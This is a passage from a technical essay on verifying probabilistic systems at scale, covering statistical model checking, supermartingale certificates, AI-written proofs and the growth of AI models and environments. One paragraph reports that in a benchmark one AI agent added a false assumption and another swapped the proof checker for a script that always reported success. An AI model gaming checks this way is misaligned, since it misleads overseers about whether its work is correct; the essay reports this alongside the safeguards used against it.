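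The proof covers less than the success rate might suggest. Once the tree has fixed the actions, the large MDP becomes a Markov chain, and a program can compute the chain's probability of reaching the target. That probability is a guaranteed lower bound on the highest any policy can achieve, or an upper bound on the lowest. The results for the small versions prove nothing about the large one, so someone still has to analyse its Markov chain. In four cases the chain was too hard to solve exactly, so Azeem and colleagues estimated its value by simulation.

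A one-sided bound is often enough for a controller. If the learned policy crashes a robot with probability 0.03 and the limit is 0.05, it doesn't matter whether another policy would do better. But a one-sided bound from a learned attack isn't enough to show that a system is safe from an attacker. If the attack succeeds with probability 0.03, the risk is at least 0.03, but safety requires that no attack succeeds with probability above 0.05. As Azeem and colleagues explain, an upper bound is inherently harder to get because it is a claim about every policy. It requires a method such as partial exploration, or a certificate.

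### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates a probability by simulating the system many times and counting how often the requirement holds. It only has to store the current state of one run, so it can handle models of practically any size. For a Markov chain, the number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Let p be the true probability and p̂ the share of n independent runs in which the requirement holds. The inequality limits the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more:

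P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep the probability of such an error below δ, we need 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives 2nε² ≥ ln(2/δ), and therefore

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

| Error ε | Confidence 1 − δ | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99.9999% | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1,844,440 |

The formula doesn't contain the number of states, so 18,445 runs are enough for a model with three states or with 3^40. Raising the confidence takes fairly few extra runs, but ten times the precision requires 100 times as many runs.

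The length of each run can still depend on the model. In the 21-state model, where a run ends after 20 heads in a row, an average run takes about two million coin tosses, so 18,445 runs would take nearly 40 billion. When a requirement has no time limit, a simulator may also be unable to determine whether an unfinished run will ever reach the target. In the tests by Azeem and colleagues, the simulator aborted on several models because the runs were too long.

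### Failures too rare to observe

An error of 0.01 is useless if the requirement is that a failure has probability at most 10^-9. The best case for a tester is to simulate many runs and see no failures at all. If the true probability were above 10^-9, the chance of n runs without a failure would be less than

(1 − 10^-9)^n ≈ e^(−n/10^9)

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in at most one of every 10^9 runs, a tester needs n ≥ 10^9 × ln 20, or about 3 × 10^9 runs without a failure. At 1,000 runs per second, this would take about 35 days. If one run failed, the tester would need about 4.7 × 10^9 runs in total to support the same claim. Exhaustive model checking doesn't have this problem, because it follows rare transitions as easily as common ones.

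Two techniques make rare failures easier to simulate. Importance sampling raises the probability of a failure and corrects for this afterwards. For example, if a message gets lost with probability 0.000001, the program can simulate the loss with probability 0.5 and count each one as 0.000002 of a loss. Importance splitting divides the way to a failure into stages and starts many new runs from each stage reached. Suppose a queue overflows when it reaches six customers, and the chance of getting from each stage to the next is 0.03. The overflow has probability 0.03^6, or about 7 × 10^-10, but the program only has to estimate six probabilities of 0.03.

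The QComp 2023 report by Andriushchenko and colleagues compares five tools on ten rare-event problems. DFTRES uses importance sampling, while FIG and modes can use splitting. RAGTIMER, a tool for chemical reactions, builds a small part of the state space and computes a lower bound from it. The table shows the statistical tools' results on four of the problems after 30 minutes. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a dash means the report gives no result.

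| Event | Exact value | DFTRES | FIG | modes | RAGTIMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue reaches six before it empties | 9.23 × 10^-10 | 9.2 × 10^-10 ± 2 × 10^-14 | 9.3 × 10^-10 ± 2 × 10^-11 | 9.1 × 10^-10 ± 8 × 10^-11 | – |
| Queue reaches six within a time limit | 9.00 × 10^-8 | 1.3 × 10^-8 ± 5 × 10^-9 | 9.1 × 10^-8 ± 2 × 10^-8 | 9.1 × 10^-8 ± 3 × 10^-9 | – |
| Two-reaction system reaches a threshold | 3.06 × 10^-7 | – | – | 3.0 × 10^-7 ± 3 × 10^-9 | at least 3.0 × 10^-7 |
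| Six-reaction system reaches a threshold | 1.70 × 10^-7 | – | – | 1.8 × 10^-7 ± 8 × 10^-9 | at least 2.8 × 10^-18 |

Plain simulation would need billions of runs to produce even a few events as rare as the one in the top row, so these techniques can save a great deal of computation. But they can also underestimate the probability of a failure, which makes a system look safer than it is, and give intervals that exclude the true value. On the queue with a time limit, DFTRES's estimate was about a seventh of the true probability, and its intervals missed the true value after 1, 5, 10 and 30 minutes. This might have happened because the altered probabilities rarely led runs along the main routes to a failure, which can make both the estimate and its apparent error too small.

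RAGTIMER's lower bounds were correct in both cases, but its bound for the system with six reactions was about 60 billion times too low. No technique was best for every problem. On the fault trees, which describe how component failures combine to make the whole system fail, FIG and modes found no useful way to divide the runs into stages and used plain simulation instead.

### Simulating a model with choices

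Simulating an MDP requires a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. An MDP with 100 states and two actions in each has 2^100 policies that choose an action based only on the current state. A tool can try random policies and keep the most promising ones, but this works badly if good policies are rare. In tests by Azeem and colleagues, the best policy gets the messages of all five CSMA stations through with probability 0.70, while the one found by random sampling reached only 0.41. If the target event had been a failure, the simulation would have seriously underestimated its worst-case probability.

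Brázdil and colleagues also describe a version of partial exploration that uses simulated runs when the transition probabilities are unknown. It gives upper and lower bounds that are correct with a probability chosen in advance. But it requires an upper limit on the number of states and a lower limit on the transition probabilities, and the number of runs depends on both. Their experiments covered only the version that is given the model.

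The table compares what each method guarantees, what its cost depends on and when it fails:

| Method | Guarantee | What the cost depends on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging bisimilar states | Exact | Number of groups, plus the work of finding them | Few states behave exactly alike |
| Abstraction | Upper and lower bounds | Number of groups | The bounds are too far apart to settle the requirement |
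| Path shortcutting | Exact, for one requirement on a Markov chain | Number of states and transitions, before and after the cuts | The removed states have many transitions in and out |
| Partial exploration | Upper and lower bounds | Number of states that runs are likely to reach | The probability is spread over most of the states |
| Solving in pieces | Exact, or bounds | Size of the parts and the number of connections | The parts influence one another at every step |
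| Policies from small instances | One-sided bound, after analysis of the large Markov chain | Size of the small versions and of the large Markov chain | The best decisions depend on something missing from the small versions |
| Statistical model checking | Correct with a chosen probability, for a fixed policy | Number and length of the runs | Failures are rare, or the worst policy is unknown |
| Rare-event simulation | Confidence interval, which can be misleading | Number and length of the runs | The simulation misses the main routes to a failure |

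## Can a certificate replace the search, and can AI systems find it?

A certificate can prove an upper bound on risk that holds under every policy, and checking it doesn't always require searching the state space.

The usual certificate for probabilities is a supermartingale. This is a function V that gives every state s a number and meets three conditions:

1. V(s) is never negative.
2. V(s) is at least 1 in every bad state.
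3. From any state that isn't bad, the average value of V after one step is at most V(s). If the model has choices, this must be true for every action.

The probability of ever reaching a bad state from s is then at most V(s). To see why, suppose the system stops as soon as it reaches a bad state. By the third condition, the average value of V never rises above V(s). If the system has reached a bad state with probability p, the runs that reached one contribute at least p to the average, and the other runs contribute at least zero. So p can't exceed V(s).

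For example, a random walk goes up by one with probability 0.4 and down by one with probability 0.6. It stops at 0 and is unsafe at N. Let V(k) = 1.5^(k−N), which is always positive and equals 1 at N. From any k between 0 and N, the average value after one step is

0.4 × 1.5^(k+1−N) + 0.6 × 1.5^(k−1−N)

= (0.6 + 0.4) × 1.5^(k−N) = V(k)

The walk stops at 0, so V doesn't change there either. The risk from 1 is therefore at most 1.5^(1−N), which is about 4 × 10^-18 for N = 100. The exact risk is 0.5/(1.5^N − 1), or about 1.2 × 10^-18, roughly a third of the bound. A tester would need about 8 × 10^17 simulated runs without a failure to support the same bound with 95% confidence. At 1,000 runs per second, that would take about 26 million years.

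The same two-line algebraic proof works for every N, even N = 10^15, where value iteration would need 8,000 TB to store a single list of values.

Certificates can also work for systems whose parts run at the same time. A hundred of these walks side by side, each with N = 100, have 101^100 combined states, which take about 666 bits to represent. The sum of their 100 certificates meets all three conditions, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the sum is at least 1 as soon as any walk reaches 100. If every walk starts at 1, the probability that any of them becomes unsafe is at most 4 × 10^-16. The walks don't have to be independent, and an adversary may choose the probability of going up at each step, as long as it never exceeds 0.4.

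### Neural networks that propose certificates

Someone had to think of the function 1.5^(k−N). A machine controlled by a neural network usually has no such simple formula, so researchers use programs to search for a suitable function. Older programs choose from a restricted family, such as low-degree polynomials. A neural network can represent more complicated functions, and *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) shows in an example that adding neurons brings the bound closer to the true probability.

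*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses neural certificates for systems that move through continuous space. The system must reach a target with probability at least ρ without first entering an unsafe region. The certificate's value is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe region. Until the system reaches the target, the value must fall on average by at least a fixed amount per step, which rules out runs that wander forever.

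The function 1.5^(k−N) stays level on average, so it doesn't meet this last condition, but a function with a smaller base does. Because 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6/1.2 = 0.98, the function 1.2^(k−1) falls by an average of 2% per step. It equals 1 at the start and about 7 × 10^7 at 100. This proves that the walk reaches 0 without reaching 100 with probability at least 1 − 1.4 × 10^-8. The bound on the risk is weaker than before, but the proof now also covers whether the walk reaches the target.

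Badings and colleagues find their certificates as follows:

1. Train a policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour but guarantees nothing.
2. Train a second network, the candidate certificate, to meet the conditions at randomly chosen states.
3. Divide the state space into cells and check a stricter version of the conditions at the centre of each cell.
4. If a cell fails but its centre meets the original conditions, split the cell and check the smaller ones. If the centre violates a condition, add it to the training examples and return to step 2, adjusting the policy as well.

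The stricter conditions in step 3 account for all the states between the centres. Suppose the average value after one step can change by at most K per unit of distance, and no state in the cell is further than τ from the centre. The program then requires

(average value after one step from the centre) + τK < (lowest value of V in the cell)

If this is true at the centre, the average value falls from every state in the cell. The program uses interval bound propagation to get a safe estimate of the lowest value. It passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to produce a range certain to contain every output. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) checks its networks in the same way for systems where the noise acts continuously instead of in steps.

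### The cost of checking a neural certificate

The networks in these experiments are small. The policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, so a certificate for a two-dimensional system has about 33,500 parameters. Badings and colleagues ran each test ten times with different random seeds and, except for the four-dimensional system, allowed 30 minutes per run:

| System | Dimensions | Highest probability proved | Average time | Failed runs |
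|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds | 0 |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds | 1 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds | 0 |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds | 0 |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds | 1 |
| Four-dimensional system | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 minutes | 5 |

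Checking probably takes most of this time. A typical test needed three to ten rounds of checks at around 20 seconds each, or 60 to 200 seconds, which is close to the running time of the two-dimensional tests.

High probabilities make checking harder because the certificate has to be steeper, and a steep function requires small cells. For 99.9999%, the certificate must climb from 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe region. Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead, which only has to climb from 0 to about 13.8. In one of their examples, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide, which reduces the number of cells in two dimensions by a factor of at least 3,600. Without this change and a better way of estimating K, their program could prove no more than 80% for the pendulum or for collision avoidance.

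The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 1,000 divisions along each axis, two dimensions give 10^6 cells, four give 10^12 and ten give 10^30. Each extra dimension adds about ten bits to the size of the grid, so state explosion returns when checking the certificate. Splitting only the cells that fail the check reduces the number of cells but doesn't remove the exponential growth. Badings and colleagues also considered logic solvers that analyse the network directly, but these don't scale to large networks.

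*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can produce a certificate as a by-product, which may make certificates easier to find. A policy's value function gives the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and the system receives a reward of 1 per step in the states it is meant to reach. The highest possible value is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If a state outside the rewarded set has value 4.5, the average value after one step must be 4.5/0.9 = 5. The difference from the maximum therefore falls on average from 5.5 to 5, as a certificate requires.

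The theorem covers continuous state spaces, but the experiments used only a finite grid world, where the program could compute the value function by solving its equations. The experiments also used requirements that the policy meets with probability 1. In a large system, a trained network would only approximate the value function, so a program would still have to check the conditions everywhere.

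### Language models that write proofs

The proof for the random walk didn't need a grid because it used algebra, which covers every state at once. Programs called proof assistants, such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean, can check such arguments step by step. Each relies on a small trusted part, the kernel, to reject invalid steps, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. They can also check proofs that no one could read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean's developers confirmed a proof of roughly 17 million lines the day after its announcement.

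Writing the proofs has taken the most labor. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of C code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that its original proof took about 20 person-years and that the proofs now run to roughly 200,000 lines. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on proofs from the project, leaving out the theorems they tested it on. The model proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems.

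General-purpose models now do better on some projects. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs from the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts share memory, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones without access to the internet or the project's history. If Coq rejected a proof, the model received the error and could try again up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79.2% of them at the first attempt. This took about 380 hours, an average of 321 seconds per lemma, and the longest lemma took 4.7 hours.

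The model could have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial lemmas, its proofs differ from the published ones. They also gave it 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs yet, from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, and it proved all of them in under two hours.

However, human experts had already divided the theory into lemmas and stated each one, which may have been the harder part of the work. The Coq original has 49 lemmas, while the Lean version has 72 smaller ones. The model's first attempts succeeded 90.3% of the time in Lean, compared with 75.5% in Coq.

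In a new project, the prover has to find these intermediate steps itself. For a safety property, the main one is usually an invariant, a condition that stays true after every step, like those IC3 builds. *Quokka* (2025), which has language models propose invariants for program loops, gives a simple example. If x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, x can never be 700, because 700 is a multiple of 7. An invariant also has to be strong enough to prove the property. "x is a whole number" might be true at every step, but it wouldn't rule out 700.

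*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find invariants for designs of real systems. One task uses the data store etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that servers use to elect a leader. The agent has to prove that two servers never lead in the same term. Its invariant is that every leader has votes from a quorum, normally a majority, and that no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities share at least one server, so two leaders would need that server to have voted for both in the same term. The argument works for any number of servers, while a model checker that stores every state needs the number fixed in advance. The agents use model checkers mainly to test possible invariants on small cases before trying to prove them.

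The full collection has 265 properties from 95 designs. The evaluation used 70 properties from 12 designs that still challenge agents, since the researchers retire tasks that have become too easy. These are the results at the highest effort setting, where a property counts as proved if at least one of three runs succeeded:

| Model | Properties proved, out of 70 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | $329 |
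| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | $31 |

GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $11 per proved property, including failed attempts. More effort helped only a little. At its lowest effort setting, the model proved 25 properties for $98.

Neural certificates take a lot of computation to check, but in these tests most failures happened because the agent didn't find a proof. Of 2,068 failed attempts, only 21 ran out of checking time. In 1,455, the agent left the proof incomplete, often because it hadn't found a strong enough invariant. In another 537, it passed the whole problem to an automatic solver instead of breaking it down.

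The choice of invariant made a large difference in verifying the design of ZooKeeper, which coordinates distributed software. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs without proving either of the two leadership properties. GPT-6 Astra proved both properties by treating both recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit as claims of support for a leader. No model could prove that Wildfire, a cache protocol, satisfies the memory rules it is meant to implement.

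A proof assistant protects against false proofs only if the agent can't change the statement being proved or the checker. Cheng and colleagues caught one agent adding a false assumption, which makes anything provable, and another replacing the checker with a script that always reported success. Their system keeps the design and the required property read-only and repeats the final check in a clean environment.

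Both Kan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues work outside the companies that built the models they tested. Developers' own claims are harder to assess. For example, Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its agent Aleph had solved 94% of VeriSoftBench and 100% of Verina, two benchmarks for software verification. The company says Verina's creators confirmed the 100% figure, but it mentions no such confirmation of the 94% figure in its announcement.

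### Will AI progress increase verification capacity?

If AI systems can write proofs cheaply, verification might improve along with the systems it checks. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He expects fully automatic proofs to make verification far cheaper, and programmers could use AI-written code without reviewing it by hand if it came with a proof. He adds that a proof checker would reject the plausible nonsense that language models produce.

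The Iris results support the first of these reasons. Kan and colleagues write that a difficult lemma can take an expert hours or days, while the model averaged about five minutes per lemma. A proof that covers all states at once also avoids the memory limits of value iteration. But the measured successes were on programs and designs that people had already described in a formal language. No language model in these tests had to find a supermartingale or prove anything about a model learned from data.

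Proofs that take less effort to produce still need a correct specification. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first define how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Specifications can also be long. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) puts the simplest abstract specification of seL4 at about 3,000 lines, for about 10,000 lines of C.

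Specifications also contain mistakes. While preparing their tasks, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in specifications that engineers had, in most cases, already tested heavily with model checkers. MongoDB's specification wrongly allowed a transaction using two routers to read data from two different times. Model checking had missed this because it used only one router. An agent found the mistake, so AI systems can help to correct specifications as well as prove them.

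AI systems can also write verified programs that don't do what their users want. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote more than 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust for programs that check the answers of other solvers. One of these programs passed formal verification but could print the wrong verdict because of a fault in its output stage. In this and the other cases the paper describes, the agent's own checks had passed, and independent review or testing found the defect.

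A proof also inherits any error in the model. If the random walk really goes up with probability 0.45 instead of 0.4, its risk starting from 1 is about 4 × 10^-10, or 350 million times what the model predicts.

Another objection is that a short certificate may not exist. For programs with loops and unlimited memory, *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) notes that generating invariants is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can do it for every program. A finite model always has a certificate, because the exact probabilities of reaching a bad state meet all three conditions. But this certificate may be a list with one number per state, which the user wanted to avoid.

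Complexity theory suggests that some safe systems with short descriptions have no short certificate. Deciding whether a system described by yes-or-no variables can reach a bad state is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. If every safe system of this kind had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, PSPACE would equal a class called NP, and most researchers believe the two are different. Even a more capable AI system could not find a short certificate where none exists.

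A safety margin can make a short certificate possible even when a model is irregular. Suppose each position in the random walk has its own probability of going up, with no pattern. The exact risk depends on every probability, but if none exceeds 0.4, the function 1.5^(k−N) still proves a risk of at most 4 × 10^-18 for N = 100. A requirement close to the exact risk might need a certificate that reflects all of the probabilities, so a designer who leaves a wide margin may also make the system much easier to verify.

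## How fast have AI models and their environments grown?

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over roughly the same period, the largest published parameter count rose by only about 10% a year. The environments AI systems act in have also grown, from small games to whole computers and the internet, but researchers have no agreed way to measure their size. Which kind of growth matters for verification depends on what the verifier has to prove.

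### Parameters

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, about 1,500 times as many. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at 1.8 trillion, though OpenAI has never published the figure.

According to *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the parameter counts of AI models doubled about every 40 months from 1952 to 2018. From 2018 to 2022 they doubled every four months, or about eightfold a year, and the largest model reached 2 trillion parameters. But the data fit this faster trend only loosely, and the 27 models above 70 billion parameters showed no clear growth. The largest models may therefore have stopped growing by 2022, while smaller ones were still catching up.

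Omdia, a market research firm, gives a more exact figure for the slowdown. It claims that frontier models have grown by about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021 (reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum*, 2026, and BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*, 2026). Harrowell, an Omdia analyst, had earlier written that nobody had released a larger model since GPT-4. In UKTIN's *AI data center chip demand to reach $151bn in 2029*, he dates the standstill to January 2021. He probably had in mind the Switch Transformer, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that Google researchers published that month.

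To test the claim, we have to separate total parameters from active ones. Most of today's largest models are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The total includes every expert, while the active parameters are only those the model uses for one token. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, according to *Kimi K3*, the description published with it. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, or 3.7%.

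Companies usually disclose the sizes of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In the table below, the figures for GShard and Kimi K2 come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The figures for the DeepSeek models come from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) gives the size of Muse Spark Open, and Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) gives the size of Mistral Large 4. A dash means these sources give no figure.

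| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| GShard | 2020 | over 600 billion | – |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | – |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
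| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 billion | 8 or 16 billion |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1 trillion | – |

Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) calls Kimi K3 the largest open-weight model to date and reports that Alibaba has announced one with 2.4 trillion parameters. From the Switch Transformer to Kimi K3, the largest published total parameter count rose by a factor of 1.75 in five and a half years, or about 11% a year. If the series ends at DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead, there is no growth. Omdia's 5% lies between these two rates, and its report came out about three months before Kimi K3.

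Starting from GPT-3 instead would give a growth rate of almost 60% a year, but GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, so this compares models with two different designs. The largest published number of active parameters has fallen since 2022, from 540 billion in Google's PaLM to 104 billion in Kimi K3.

Omdia is right that growth slowed abruptly. If eightfold annual growth had continued from 2 trillion parameters in 2022, the largest model of 2026 would have about 8 quadrillion, nearly 3,000 times as many as Kimi K3. But the data are too poor to support a figure as exact as 5%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most reliable records are accurate within a factor of 3, and the least reliable within a factor of 30. Growth of 5% a year compounds to only 28% over five years, so a threefold error at one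 end of the series could change the annual rate to anything from a 16% fall to a 31% rise.

Outsiders estimate the sizes of closed models from their prices and speeds. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, which produced 100 to 150 tokens per second. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and produced at most about 55. Erdil combined such figures with a calculation of what the chips cost to run and estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, though he warned that he could easily be wrong by a factor of two. He didn't expect models to keep shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4.

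Erdil attributes the smaller models mainly to the cost of serving users. Once millions of people use a model, training a smaller one on more text saves money because each answer costs less. Developers also learned to train small models on the output of large ones. Harrowell adds that AI agents now get much of their performance from using tools, which run on cheaper processors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about a third as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In DeepSeek's own tests, it came close to or beat the larger model on several benchmarks, but scored 45.2 to the larger model's 51.5 on a test of long documents.

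### Training compute

Compute kept growing because developers trained their models on far more text. A common estimate assumes that each active parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per training token:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.75 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
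| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.9 × 10^10 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has less than a third of GPT-3's active parameters, but its developers trained it on 110 times as many tokens, so the training took about 31 times as much compute. This estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier language models have grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x a year, they double every 5.2 months. Over six years, growth of 4x a year compounds to a factor of about 4,100, and 6x a year to about 46,700.

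Epoch AI's other estimates cover different sets of models. *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds that training compute grew 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024 for models that were in the top ten at their release. Epoch's database shows growth of 4.4x a year since 2010 for all notable models.

The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is around 1,600 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, released five years earlier, or growth of about 4.2x a year. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 operations, in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first above 10^26, in February 2025. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so newer models may well have used more compute than Grok 4.

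Training compute doesn't rise with every new model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 probably took more if we include experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of the overall growth in compute comes from higher spending, since training costs rise by 3.5x a year, much faster than chips get cheaper.

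### Atari, Go and StarCraft

The environments grew differently. Each game has a fixed size, and researchers moved on to another once AI systems had mastered it.

In the 2010s, many researchers trained AI systems on games for the Atari 2600, a console with 128 bytes of working memory. These bytes hold 1,024 bits, so the memory has 2^1024 possible settings, or about 1.8 × 10^308. This count excludes the processor's registers and may include settings that a game cannot reach.

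A rough model of Pong needs the ball's position (160 × 210 points), its velocity (say 100 values), the heights of two paddles (200 values each) and two scores from 0 to 21. Multiplying these gives about 6.5 × 10^13 states, or 46 bits. The real program also keeps timers and counters, so it can probably reach more states, but nobody has published a count of reachable states for the Atari games in general.

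In Go, each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172. An arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones touches at least one empty point. In 2016, John Tromp computed the exact number of legal positions, which is about 2.08 × 10^170 (566 bits), or 1.2% of all arrangements.

All of these positions are also reachable. If we remove a stone from a legal position, the groups next to it gain an empty point, so the position stays legal. We can therefore build any legal position by adding its stones one at a time, without captures, and a player with no stone to add can pass. The full game state also includes whose turn it is and some of the earlier positions, because the rules forbid certain repetitions.

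Go is much harder than Pong for both people and computers, yet it has fewer positions than the Atari console has memory settings. This comparison overstates the Atari's size because it counts only reachable positions for Go but all possible memory settings for the Atari.

Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues (2013) estimated the size of the original StarCraft, a war game in which players command their units in real time, in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*. With 400 units on a map of 128 × 128 squares, the number of ways to place them is

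(128 × 128)^400 = 2^5600 ≈ 10^1685

This estimate counts possible arrangements, including those with all 400 units on the same square, and treats identical units as different. If each of two players had 200 interchangeable units, the figure would drop to about 10^936, or 3,100 bits. But the estimate ignores health, buildings and resources, which would add many more states.

The best-known figure for StarCraft II is the roughly 10^26 actions a player can choose from at each step, reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019). This figure counts actions, so it can't be compared with the number of positions in Go. Players also see only part of the map, so the game is partially observable.

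### Computers, the internet and learned worlds

AI agents now operate ordinary computers by reading the screen, moving the mouse and typing. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 completed 84.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test for such agents, and 58.3% of those in the newer OSWorld 2.0. Moonshot AI doesn't say how many states either environment has.

A computer with 8 GB of memory holds about 69 billion bits, 67 million times as many as the Atari. This is a fair comparison of possible settings, but the size of a system depends heavily on how we describe it. StarCraft II, for example, needs gigabytes of memory to run, so we could count its state as thousands of bits or billions.

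On a computer, unlike in Pong, the number of reachable states is also enormous. An agent that can write files can put any sequence of bytes on the disk. With 10 GB of free space, this alone makes 2^(80 billion) states reachable. Most of these states don't affect any given task, but an agent can make almost any of those bytes matter by saving a program and later running it.

The open internet has no fixed size. Its state includes the contents of every server an agent can contact, and those contents change while the agent works. It also includes people, who may read the agent's messages and act on them. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, but such scores measure task success, not how many situations an agent could meet.

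The states of a learned world model are also hard to count. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a navigable world as video at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 1280 × 720. With 24 bits of colour per pixel, one frame has about 22 million bits. Google DeepMind says the system's visual memory goes back about a minute, and a minute of frames has about 32 billion bits. Nearly all of the possible images are noise that the network would never produce, so the number of reachable states is far smaller than these bits allow, but nobody knows how much smaller. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a kind of world model that would have no fixed number of states either, because the agent keeps learning it.

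| Environment | What the figure counts | Bits | Possible or reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 2600 | Settings of working memory | 1,024 | Possible |
| Pong, rough model | Ball, paddles and scores | 46 | Possible |
| Go | Legal board positions | 566 | Reachable |
| StarCraft | Positions of 400 units | 5,600 | Possible |
| StarCraft II | Actions at each step | 86 | Not a count of states |
| Computer with 8 GB | Settings of working memory | 69 billion | Possible |
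| Disk with 10 GB free | Contents of the free space | 80 billion | Reachable |
| Genie 3 | One minute of video | 32 billion | Possible |
| Open internet | – | – | No agreed count |

### The number of possible contexts

For a language model, the text it has received so far is part of the environment. With a vocabulary of 10^5 tokens, a history of 1,000 tokens has

(10^5)^1000 = 10^5000

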